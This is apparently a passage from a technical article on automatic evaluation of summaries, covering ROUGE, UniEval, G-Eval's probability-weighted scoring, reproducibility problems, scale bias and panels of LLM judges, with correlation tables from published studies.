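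One summary of an article about the footballer Harry Kane shows why separate scores are useful. It says that Kane "has been released from the awards ceremony on Sunday" and "features in a new animation". The sentences are grammatical, but the summary is incoherent and partly false.

| Dimension | Experts (0 to 1) | UniEval |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Factual consistency | 0.25 | 0.41 |
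| Fluency | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Relevance | 0.33 | 0.28 |

ROUGE-1 gave this summary 0.44, which doesn't reveal which of these qualities is missing.

UniEval needs the source to score coherence and factual consistency, and a reference to score relevance. Its main weakness is its training data. The damaged examples were made with simple rules, such as shuffling words or inserting a sentence from another article, and current language models seldom make those errors. None of the damaged examples resembles a summary that exaggerates a finding or leaves out an important condition. The good examples were references, so UniEval also learned to treat any faults in the references as signs of quality.

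### When the references are poor

Reference summaries in news datasets often have such faults. In XSum, the reference is the first sentence of a BBC article and the source is the rest of the article, so the reference can contain facts that the source doesn't. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had people rate the references in XSum and CNN/DailyMail together with summaries from 18 model set-ups (*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, 2023). Raters scored each summary 0 or 1 for factual consistency, and the XSum references averaged 0.37, lower than all but one of the set-ups tested on XSum. The same references averaged 4.13 out of 5 for coherence.

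How well the metrics matched human ratings depended on the quality of the references. On XSum, where the references were bad, the system-level Kendall correlation between ROUGE-L and human ratings was 0.71 for coherence but −0.27 for factual consistency, so systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be rated less factually consistent. BERTScore had almost the same correlations, 0.70 and −0.23, since comparing meanings instead of words doesn't help if the reference is wrong. On CNN/DailyMail, where the references were better, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.72 with relevance.

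The choice of reference affects the result, even when all the references are good. *References Matter* ranked the systems 100 times, each time using one randomly chosen human reference per article. The ROUGE rankings agreed only weakly to moderately with each other, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Rankings by metrics that compare meanings were more stable. A team with only one reference per article can't tell how much its ROUGE ranking depends on who wrote the references.

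Using more references per article tends to raise the correlation between reference-based metrics and human ratings. In *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024), researchers gradually replaced the references for scientific papers with random sentences from the source. ROUGE-1 combined with a reference-free metric was less sensitive to the bad references than ROUGE-1 alone. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, references written by LLMs brought reference-based metrics closer to human ratings than the original references did. LLM-written references cost little, but they are less varied than summaries by people, so they may favour systems that write in a similar way.

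### People preferred the summaries with lower scores

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) changed how many researchers saw ROUGE. The best summarisation systems at the time were trained on thousands of articles paired with reference summaries, whereas GPT-3 could summarise an article given only a short instruction. The study compared GPT-3 with BRIO and T0. BRIO had been the best system on the standard news datasets and was trained to imitate their references. T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarisation on some of the same datasets.

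GPT-3 might have seen older articles during training, so the researchers collected 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. Three people read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst. The researchers didn't define quality for them, but told them to choose what they would like to see when browsing the web. About 30% of BRIO's BBC summaries were obviously broken (one read "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus"), so the researchers replaced them to make the comparison fair.

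The new articles had no references, so the researchers calculated ROUGE on 500 older articles from each standard dataset. The table shows how often the majority picked each system as best, next to its ROUGE-L score on the older articles from the same news source. Ties were possible, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

| System | Best, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Best, BBC | ROUGE-L, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
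| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |

GPT-3 was the clear favourite with both sets of readers but had the lowest ROUGE-L score on both datasets. Researchers had generally trusted differences of five points or more, but here summaries that readers liked less scored 7 and 20 points higher. GPT-3 also scored below BRIO on BERTScore, at 0.858 against 0.864 on CNN and 0.869 against 0.901 on the BBC.

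The likely cause is that BRIO and T0 had learned the style of the references and GPT-3 hadn't. Results on a fourth dataset, Newsroom, support this explanation. Newsroom was the only dataset of the four that T0 had not trained on, and GPT-3 scored slightly higher than T0 on it, 22.2 against 21.4. PEGASUS, a model trained on Newsroom, scored 35.7.

Goyal and colleagues also tested seven reference-free metrics, including checkers based on question answering and on entailment (whether one text follows from another), but none reproduced the human ranking for both news sources. Some of these checkers, such as UniEval, had been trained with references as good examples, and researchers had tested the others only on older systems.

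All three readers agreed that GPT-3's summary was best for fewer than 30% of the articles. Its summaries were also longer, at about 28 words against 20 for the BBC, which may be why some readers preferred them. These models are now obsolete, but the comparison is still unfair to any system that hasn't learned from a dataset's references. ROUGE is more useful for comparing systems of the same kind. When Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues compared only LLMs on CNN/DailyMail, a lead of more than five ROUGE-L points usually meant better human ratings.

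### Where counting words still works

Overlap metrics cost almost nothing to run, and the same texts and settings always produce the same score, even years later. A commercial LLM judge can change when its provider updates the model. ROUGE also contains no language model, so it can't give higher scores to summaries written in its own style, although it does give higher scores to systems that imitate the references.

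Exact matching is reasonable when the exact words matter. A summary of a prescription, for example, should repeat the drug's name and dose rather than paraphrase them. Overlap also works well when a summary is meant to reproduce a reference's content. On REALSumm, where people checked how many of the reference's content units each summary contained, ROUGE-1 had a summary-level correlation of 0.50 with the human scores. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, BERTScore reached 0.44 and the best version of BARTScore reached 0.49.

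Word overlap can help even without a reference summary if the summary is compared with its source. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) tested this on hotel highlights, short promotional sentences that an LLM writes from a hotel's description and reviews. Between 19 and 22 people checked each of 120 highlights for errors. The paper then scored each highlight against the hotel description with several metrics and compared the scores with the percentage of people who had found an invented claim.

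| Metric | Spearman correlation (sign ignored) |
|---|---|
| Entailment model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| BLEU (shared n-grams) | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.41 |
| LaBSE (one embedding for the whole text) | 0.12 |
| Older entailment model (DeBERTa) | 0.08 |

Simple word overlap did better than every method except the newer entailment model. With only 120 highlights, the small differences between word overlap and both that model and BERTScore could be due to chance, but its lead over the methods at the bottom of the table is too large to be explained that way. Embeddings of whole texts failed because a highlight about a hotel resembles a description of a hotel even when one detail is invented.

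Word overlap detects such details if they introduce new words. One highlight in the annotation guidelines includes views of Tampa Bay from a "pet-friendly hotel", although the description never mentions pets. "Pet-friendly" has no match in the description, so the score falls. If the description had said that the hotel was not pet-friendly, the word would have matched and the metric would have missed the false claim. Harmless phrases such as "a local gem" also lower the score. Matching only the names of people and places was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05.

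Correlations were much weaker in a second test, in which two raters marked the errors in each of 496 highlights. The number of raters who found an error had a correlation of only 0.17 with word overlap and 0.22 with the entailment model's score. Poor ratings probably explain part of the drop. Only 24% of the raters passed the attention checks, and when experts at the hotel search company trivago reviewed a sample of the marked passages, they found no error in slightly more than half.

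Schmidtová and colleagues tested LLM judges only on this second set, where GPT-4o marked far too many errors and o3-mini far too few. Their results therefore don't show whether word overlap would beat an LLM judge on the same ratings. They support using word overlap as a quick check for unsupported claims in short texts that stay close to the source's wording. Word overlap with the source can't measure whether a summary is coherent or includes the most important content, and a sentence copied from the source gets a perfect score even if it is trivial.

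## How G-Eval and other LLM judges produce a score

UniEval's developers trained it on thousands of examples for each quality dimension. An LLM judge needs only written instructions, so a team can add a new dimension in minutes. How well the judge agrees with people depends on the wording of those instructions and on how software converts its response into a score. Many later studies build on G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues introduced in 2023.

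### The prompt

G-Eval scores one quality dimension at a time, with a separate prompt for each. The prompt for coherence has four parts.

| Part | Author | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Task introduction | People | The model will get one summary of a news article and must rate it on one metric |
| Criteria | People | Coherence, from 1 to 5, with the definition used in SummEval |
| Evaluation steps | The model | Read the article and find its key points; check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order; assign a score |
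| Form | People | The article, the summary, and the word "Coherence:" followed by a blank |

The developers get the evaluation steps by giving the model the introduction and the criteria, followed by the line "Evaluation Steps:", which the model continues with a numbered list. Liu, Iter and colleagues call this "auto chain-of-thought", after a technique in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In G-Eval, however, the model writes the steps once for each dimension, before it gets any summary, and the same steps go into every prompt for that dimension. The form is marked "scores ONLY", so the model writes no reasoning about the individual summary.

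Generated steps can contain mistakes. The steps for coherence include checking whether the summary covers the article's main topic and key points, which belongs to relevance under SummEval's definitions. In a figure in the May 2023 preprint by Liu, Iter and colleagues, the last step is to assign a score "on a scale of 1 to 10" on which 5 is the highest. The final paper gives the scale as 1 to 5. Anyone who uses generated steps should read them before scoring thousands of summaries.

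### From probabilities to a score

When a language model fills in the form, it first calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one. A simple judge keeps only the digit that comes out. G-Eval uses the probabilities of all the digits on the scale:

Score = the sum, over every score s on the scale, of p(s) × s

Suppose that for summary X, the model assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05 to the scores 1 to 5. The G-Eval score is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.15. A judge that returns the most likely digit would give 3. The table also includes a second invented summary, Y, whose most likely digit is also 3.

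| Summary | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely digit | G-Eval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.15 |
| Y | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.70 |

The weighting fixes two problems with plain digits. First, many summaries get the same score because models usually return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, as Liu, Iter and colleagues found. Second, a single digit often dominates, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the scores hardly vary and can't correlate well with human ratings. In the example, X and Y tie on the plain digit, but X gets a higher weighted score because the model gave 4 more probability for X than for Y. The weighting doesn't help when the model is nearly certain. For example, if the probability is 0.98 for 3 and 0.01 each for 2 and 4, the weighted score is 3.00.

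The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 returned token probabilities, but GPT-4 did not. Liu, Iter and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 fill in each form 20 times at a temperature of 1, which means the software picks each token with the probability the model assigned it. They estimated each digit's probability as the share of responses with that digit. If the 20 responses for summary X contain one 1, three 2s, nine 3s, six 4s and one 5, the estimated probabilities match those in the table, and the score is the average response, 63/20 = 3.15.

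With the probabilities for X, an average of 20 responses has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so two batches of 20 for the same summary would typically differ by about 0.2. That is enough to reverse the order of two summaries of similar quality.

### Results on SummEval

Both models are now obsolete, but researchers still cite the results on SummEval. The table gives summary-level Spearman correlations with the human ratings. GPTScore is an earlier method that, like BARTScore, scores a summary by the probability a model (here GPT-3.5) assigns to its words.

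| Method | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.184 | 0.187 | 0.159 | 0.290 | 0.205 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.165 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| GPTScore | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.417 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
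| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

Most of G-Eval's lead came from GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, G-Eval did worse than UniEval, a much smaller model, and about as well as GPTScore. On coherence, UniEval almost matched G-Eval with GPT-4.

Liu, Iter and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. GPT-4's printed average fell from 0.514 to 0.502 without the probabilities and to 0.500 without the evaluation steps. When they asked GPT-4 only for a score from 1 to 5 on each dimension, with no introduction, criteria or steps, the average was 0.479, still slightly above UniEval's. The probabilities mattered more for GPT-3.5, whose average fell from 0.401 to 0.346 without them.

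The printed averages for GPT-4 contain an error. The four scores in its row average about 0.536, not 0.514. In the May 2023 preprint, Liu, Iter and colleagues reported the same GPT-4 scores for coherence, factual consistency and relevance, but a lower fluency score, 0.455. Both versions print the same averages.

| GPT-4 set-up | Printed average | Mean of the preprint's four scores | Mean of the final paper's four scores |
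|---|---|---|---|
| Full G-Eval | 0.514 | 0.523 | 0.536 |
| Without probabilities | 0.502 | 0.503 | 0.519 |
| Without evaluation steps | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.520 |

For the two reduced set-ups, the printed averages match the preprint's scores to within rounding. The researchers evidently put new fluency scores in the final paper without updating the averages. The best-known figure, 0.514, matches neither version and may come from a still earlier draft. The mismatch is smaller in the GPT-3.5 row, where the scores average 0.409 but the printed average is 0.401. These discrepancies don't change which method came first, but they are large enough that differences of one or two hundredths between G-Eval and another method mean little.

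### Why ties distort Kendall's coefficient

Removing the probabilities lowered GPT-4's average Spearman correlation but raised its average Kendall correlation from 0.418 to 0.446. Liu, Iter and colleagues attribute the rise to ties, which Kendall's coefficient counts as neither agreement nor disagreement. Adding weighted scores to the earlier τ-b example of five summaries shows the effect.

| Rank from people | Plain digit | Weighted score |
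|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.4 |

The plain digits leave four of the ten pairs tied and have a τ-b of 0.52. The weighted scores order the other six pairs the same way. They also break the four ties, two correctly and two incorrectly, and τ-b falls to 0.40. Spearman's coefficient rises from 0.58 to 0.60.

The pairs of summaries that a judge scores equally are usually the hardest to rank. A judge that leaves them tied avoids most of the penalty for ranking them wrongly, so its Kendall correlation can be higher than that of a judge that ranks every pair. Kendall correlation is therefore a poor way to compare judges that return whole numbers, which produce more ties, with judges that return decimals.

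### Testing the evaluation steps again

The gain from the evaluation steps was small. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) examined whether it would hold for another model and another task. They had ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) rate each SummEval summary 20 times and averaged the ratings. The table gives Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Chiang and Lee calculated them over all 1,600 summaries at once, so they are not comparable with the summary-level figures above.

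| Prompt | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, score only (G-Eval) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| No steps, score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| No steps, free response | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| No steps, score then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| No steps, analysis then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

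The steps improved the correlation for three dimensions and reduced it for fluency, and all four differences were statistically significant. On Topical-Chat, a dataset of rated replies in conversations, the steps made no significant difference for three of four qualities and clearly reduced the correlation for the fourth, which is whether a reply is based on the facts supplied. Chiang and Lee noted that the generated steps often only paraphrase the criteria, so they add little information.

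Asking for reasons helped much more. Both prompts that asked for an explanation or analysis beat G-Eval's on every dimension, whether the reasons came before or after the score. An analysis written first could improve the score that follows, but an explanation written afterwards can't influence the score, because a language model writes from left to right. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model instructed to explain its score tends to choose one that is easy to justify. Part of the gain may come simply from the wording of the request. ChatGPT mostly returned a bare number to the free-response prompt too, yet its scores agreed with people's better than under "score only" on three of the four dimensions.

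G-Eval's prompt was also sensitive to temperature. Its correlation for coherence fell from 0.450 at a temperature of 1 to 0.394 at 0.7 and 0.356 at 0.3, while the analysis prompt's correlation fell only from 0.635 to 0.589. This drop is expected when a method estimates probabilities by sampling. At a low temperature, the software picks the most likely digit more often than its probability implies, so the responses become more alike and the ties return. When Chiang and Lee added an instruction to act as a human annotator, G-Eval's correlation for coherence fell to 0.308, but the analysis prompt still reached 0.589. They used only five responses per summary for these tests because they had found that using more changed the results little.

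### Attempts to reproduce G-Eval

Chiang and Lee couldn't reproduce the published figures even with G-Eval's own code and released GPT-4 responses. The fluency responses came from prompts without the evaluation steps used for the other three dimensions. The released fluency prompt also used different criteria from SummEval's raters and a scale of 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 5. Chiang and Lee calculated a Kendall correlation of 0.457 for fluency from the released responses. This is close to the 0.455 in the final G-Eval paper but far from the 0.378 in the preprint, so the preprint's figure was probably wrong or came from other responses.

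Microsoft's *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts* describes a new version of G-Eval with rewritten prompts and better software for reading the scores. Its average Spearman correlation on SummEval was 0.516, almost the same as the original's published 0.514, but the correlations for individual dimensions changed much more. Fluency rose from 0.455 to 0.540, while coherence fell from 0.582 to 0.514 and relevance from 0.547 to 0.490. Microsoft gives the sampling temperature as 2, whereas the G-Eval paper gives 1.

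In *AllSummedUp*, Herserant and Guigue (2025) ran G-Eval on SummEval with two models that anyone can download, so that others could repeat the test on the same versions. They also reran UniEval.

| Method | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, Gemma 3 27B | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.52 | 4.4 hours |
| G-Eval, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.38 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.48 | 17.7 hours |
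| UniEval | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 5 minutes |

Gemma's scores for factual consistency agreed with human ratings better than GPT-4's had in 2023, but neither model's fluency scores correlated with the human ones. Herserant and Guigue reused published code where they could, so the faulty fluency prompt may have contributed. The larger model did worse than the smaller one on every dimension and took four times as long. UniEval averaged 0.43 and Gemma 0.42, because Gemma's poor result on fluency offset its gains on other dimensions.

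Even studies that use the same human ratings often give their judges different tasks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) compared the fluency instructions in three papers that tested LLM judges on SummEval. One paper used the original definition but added irrelevant material, another used a new one, and the third gave the judge no definition. SummEval's human raters also saw five summaries of an article together, while LLM judges usually see one or two. These differences may explain some of the disagreement between LLM judges and human raters.

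### Detailed criteria and the numbers on the scale

More detailed instructions brought LLM judges only small and inconsistent gains in one study. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested several models with three prompts of increasing detail, averaging 20 responses per item. On SummEval, the average Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.345 when the prompt asked only about general quality, 0.369 when it named the dimension, and 0.376 when it also defined the dimension and described what each score means. Across all eight datasets in the study, the full description raised the correlation of the small model Llama 3 8B from 0.294 to 0.352, made no difference to GPT-4 Turbo, and lowered that of Phi-3 from 0.367 to 0.334.

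Murugadoss and colleagues also tried scoring summaries without any instructions, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. They treated lower perplexity as better. The average correlation for this method on SummEval was 0.408, higher than with any of the three prompts. That average excludes the GPT models, for which they report no perplexity, although GPT-4 Turbo was the best judge when prompted. Perplexity may have done well partly because many of the old systems in SummEval wrote clumsy sentences, which are also improbable. A low temperature of 0.3 may also have reduced the correlations of the prompted scores, as it did in Chiang and Lee's test of G-Eval.

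The digits used to number a rating scale also affect the score. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models rate the coherence of summaries in SummEval on five-point scales that differed only in their numbering. Each score was the model's most likely digit, without G-Eval's weighting.

| Scale | Spearman, Llama 3.1 8B | Spearman, Qwen 2.5 14B |
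|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.384 | 0.452 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.309 | 0.468 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.257 | 0.313 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.426 | 0.336 |

Changing a scale's numbering can change how a model orders summaries, because models favour certain digits. On the scale from 2 to 6, the Llama models returned 4 for most summaries, and some of the Qwen models favoured 2. The best numbering for one model was among the worst for another.

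To correct this, Fujinuma used a smaller model from the same family, which tends to favour the same digits. The adjusted value of each digit is

log p(large model) − λ × log p(small model)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model gives 3 a probability of 0.40 and 4 a probability of 0.35, while the small model gives them 0.60 and 0.20. With λ = 0.5, the adjusted values are −0.66 for 3 and −0.25 for 4, so the judge returns 4. The small model's strong preference for 3 suggests that the large model's slight preference for it is only a habit.

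The correction raised Qwen 2.5 14B's average correlation over the four scales from 0.392 to 0.438. But on the usual scale from 1 to 5, it rose only from 0.468 to 0.470, so the method mainly recovers correlation lost by using unusual scales. It also requires access to the token probabilities of both models.

### Choosing between summaries, and checklists

LLM judges can also make pairwise choices, picking the better of two summaries without a rating scale. Fujinuma, citing earlier research, writes that these choices agree with human preferences better than direct scores do. But Shen and colleagues found that pairwise choices didn't help ChatGPT distinguish between systems of similar quality.

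To rank several systems, a team still needs software to turn the choices into scores. One way is best-worst scaling, which subtracts the percentage of comparisons a system lost from the percentage it won. A system that wins 60 of 100 comparisons and loses 40 scores +20, on a scale from −100 to +100. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, applied this method to LLM judges' choices between summaries of basketball games. They changed the human raters' instructions as little as possible for the judges, which avoids the mismatches found in the SummEval studies.

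Huidrom and Belz also combined judges into panels and averaged their scores. An earlier human evaluation of meeting summaries had been repeated twice, with contradictory results. Nine panels, each with four models, agreed closely with the original evaluation and one of the repetitions, with Pearson correlations of 0.89 or more, but had almost no correlation with the other. These correlations are between the average scores of a few systems. They are also raised by the inclusion of human-written summaries, which were easy to distinguish and came first in every evaluation. The panels shared many models, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than it appears.

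With a checklist, the judge answers a series of narrow yes-or-no questions instead of making one broad judgement. The questions might ask whether the summary names the right people or includes the outcome. The score can be the share of questions with a good answer, and a user can see which ones lowered it. The questions can also come from the summary itself. SEval-Ex, an earlier method by Herserant and Guigue, uses an LLM to split the summary and the source into short statements, similar to content units, and then compares the two sets.

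In *AllSummedUp*, the benefit of this approach depended on the model. For factual consistency, SEval-Ex using Qwen 2.5 72B had a correlation of 0.57 with the human ratings, against 0.47 for G-Eval using the same model. With Gemma 3 27B, the correlations were 0.43 for SEval-Ex and 0.62 for G-Eval. For coherence, SEval-Ex had correlations of 0.21 using Gemma and 0.27 using Qwen, much lower than G-Eval's, as expected of a method that evaluates statements separately. SEval-Ex took more than ten hours with Qwen, about twice as long as G-Eval takes for one dimension.

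### Judges that reason before they score

Many current judges are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they respond. Their providers often don't reveal token probabilities. G-Eval's formula would work less well even with those probabilities, because the reasoning usually determines the score before the model writes the digit. That digit may then have a probability close to 1, although another run could have produced a different score. To account for this variation, a team has to run the whole judgement several times and average the scores, as G-Eval did with GPT-4 in 2023, but each run now includes the cost of the reasoning.

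Many users instead take a single score from one run. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models in this way, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each judge returned its score in JSON, a structured text format from which software can reliably extract the number. The judges rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521, and they checked 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. None of these tasks was summarisation, and they need far less reading than comparing a summary with a long source, so the size of the effects may be different for summaries.

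For the ratings, Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined the ten models with three levels of prompt detail and four scales, which made 120 judges for each quality. They converted all scores to a scale from 1 to 7 and compared them with the averages of 10 to 15 human raters. On average, a judge's mean score differed from the human mean by only 0.11 points, although errors on single sentences were larger.

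The scale mattered most for toxicity, where changing it moved a judge's average score by up to 0.93 points. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 overestimated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the scale. The average error on a single sentence was 0.44 points on the finer scales (0 to 1 in hundredths, and 0 to 100), compared with 0.55 on the two coarser ones. Finer scales also produce fewer ties, so they can partly replace G-Eval's weighting when token probabilities are unavailable.

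More detailed prompts had almost no effect on sentiment ratings but reduced the average bias for toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12 points. Human raters also agreed less about toxicity (α = 0.68) than about sentiment (α = 0.86). If design choices matter more when a quality is harder to define, they may matter a good deal for coherence and relevance.

When the judges checked exam answers, their accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt, but the kind of error they made did. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. Reducing the amount of reasoning affected neither accuracy nor the kind of error. The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judges agreed on it.

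The choice of model influenced scores most consistently. Each model tended to score too high or too low on both sentiment and toxicity, but no model was reliably the best. Across the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, five different models came first for sentiment and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 was the best toxicity judge in four combinations and ninth of ten in two others, so someone who tests models with only one prompt and one scale can easily pick the wrong judge. Averaging the scores of three different models reduced the average deviation from the human ratings by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity.

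## Agreement by quality dimension, domain and document length

An LLM judge that agrees with people about the fluency of news summaries may disagree with them about what a summary of a scientific paper should contain. SummEval's sources are all short news articles, so it can't show such differences, and several research groups have tested judges on other kinds of text.

### Judges and metrics on seven datasets

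*LLM-ReSum*, a 2026 study by Huyen Nguyen and colleagues, compared 14 metrics and three LLM judges with human ratings on seven datasets. SummEval and two smaller QAGS datasets contain news summaries. The other four contain summaries of Reddit posts, patents, arXiv papers and government reports (GovReport). The judges were the open-weight models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B and Linkbricks V6 32B. They rated each quality from 1 to 5 and explained each rating in a sentence or two. The researchers also combined the three judges into panels.

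The table gives Kendall correlations with the human ratings for three of the datasets.

| Dataset and dimension | Best metric | Best single judge | Best panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, factual consistency | 0.65 (SummaC) | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| SummEval, relevance | 0.60 (Dale–Chall) | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| SummEval, coherence | 0.53 (Dale–Chall) | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| SummEval, fluency | 0.53 (SummaQA) | 0.76 | 0.77 |
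| arXiv, factual consistency | 0.70 (SummaC) | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| arXiv, relevance | 0.58 (BLANC) | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| GovReport, factual consistency | 0.52 (SummaC) | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| GovReport, relevance | 0.58 (SummaC) | −0.06 | 0.02 |

On SummEval, the judges agreed with human ratings more closely than the metrics did on all four dimensions, but the metrics were a weak baseline. The best of them for relevance and coherence was the Dale–Chall readability formula, which doesn't use the source document. Its score rises with sentence length and the share of unfamiliar words, so it may have done well only because the weaker SummEval systems wrote short or simple sentences.

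On arXiv papers, the metrics agreed with human rankings better than the LLM judges did. For factual consistency, SummaC, which checks whether the source supports each sentence of a summary, came much closer to the human ranking than any judge or panel. On GovReport, the judges did no better than chance for relevance, but one of them, Linkbricks, beat every metric for factual consistency, so the judges did not fail on long documents in general.

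The values in the table are consistent only with system-level correlations, computed over 16 systems for SummEval and 12 for each of the other two datasets. SummaC's correlation of 0.70 means that it ordered 56 of the 66 pairs of systems as people did, while the best panel, at 0.40, ordered about 46 that way. The panel's result could be due to chance, because two unrelated rankings of 12 systems have a correlation between −0.42 and 0.42 about 95% of the time. The evidence that judges do badly on long documents comes from only 12 systems per dataset and from human ratings of only 17 arXiv papers and 17 government reports.

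The correlations for the QAGS and Reddit datasets are calculated across individual summaries. The judges did better than the metrics on both QAGS datasets, with correlations of 0.62 against 0.37 on XSum and 0.65 against 0.57 on CNN/DailyMail. On Reddit posts, no metric or judge exceeded 0.38 on any dimension. The eight Reddit systems were variants of one approach, so their summaries may have been similar in quality, which would lower the correlations. The low values therefore do not show that Reddit posts are harder to judge than news.

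### Three ways of pooling judges

*LLM-ReSum* tried three ways of combining the scores from its judges:

- Averaging takes the mean of the three scores.
- Majority voting takes the most frequent score, or the median if all three differ.
- In the leader method, a fourth model, Phi-4, reads the three sets of scores and reasons and decides on a final score.

If three judges give a summary 5, 4 and 4, averaging gives 4.33 and majority voting gives 4. Majority voting discards information about how strongly the judges differ and produces more ties than averaging.

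No method was reliably the best. For factual consistency on SummEval, majority voting reached 0.84, the leader 0.82 and averaging 0.68. On GovReport, majority voting fell to 0.34, while the leader reached 0.57 and averaging 0.56.

Panels did not consistently do better than single judges, although the researchers concluded that they do. Linkbricks alone beat all three panels for relevance and coherence on SummEval, and for factual consistency on GovReport. It is at least four times as large as the other two judges, but they can outvote it when they agree. For relevance on arXiv papers, however, Linkbricks had a correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.48 for Llama and 0.53 for majority voting. A panel is mainly useful when a team doesn't know which judge suits its documents.

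### Is document length to blame?

The researchers attribute the poor results on arXiv and GovReport to length and say the documents average about 27,000 words. That figure is probably a count of characters. They also say SummEval articles average 2,160 words, but Cong and colleagues found that the longest one has 540. If the unit is characters, the long documents average about 4,500 words, far less than Llama 3.1 can read at once.

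Length also can't explain why the judge Linkbricks had a correlation of 0.66 for factual consistency on GovReport but 0.34 on arXiv, since both sets contain long documents of almost equal length.

The relevance results may partly reflect a difference between the human and LLM tasks. For arXiv and GovReport, experts made a yes-or-no decision about each summary sentence, and the human score was the average of these decisions. A summary of a few relevant sentences can therefore get full marks even if it omits most of the report. The LLM judges instead had to assess how well the summary covered the document's important information. A judge that correctly penalised omissions would then disagree with the human scores.

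*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, obtained different results by replacing direct ratings with questions and answers. To measure relevance, the model writes 6 to 12 questions about the key content of the source and tries to answer them from the summary. The score is the share it can answer. To measure factual consistency, the model writes 4 to 10 questions from the summary and answers each from both the source and the summary. Software then compares the two answers.

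The next table compares both methods using the same model, Linkbricks. For factual consistency, the question method used exact or partial matches between answers.

| Dataset and dimension | Direct rating | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval, factual consistency | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SummEval, relevance | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| arXiv, factual consistency | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| arXiv, relevance | 0.15 | 0.44 |
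| GovReport, factual consistency | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| GovReport, relevance | −0.14 | 0.52 |

On long documents, questions improved three of the four correlations, possibly because they make the model check for specific facts instead of judging the summary as a whole. The exception is factual consistency on GovReport, where the summaries run to about 450 words. Ten questions can check only some of the facts in a summary that long, so they can easily miss an error.

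Question-based prompts were no better than direct ratings on SummEval, and they were much worse for relevance. A team that summarises both short and long documents may therefore need different prompts for each. However, each long-document dataset covers only 12 systems, so the team should first test both methods on its own documents.

### Current models on long documents

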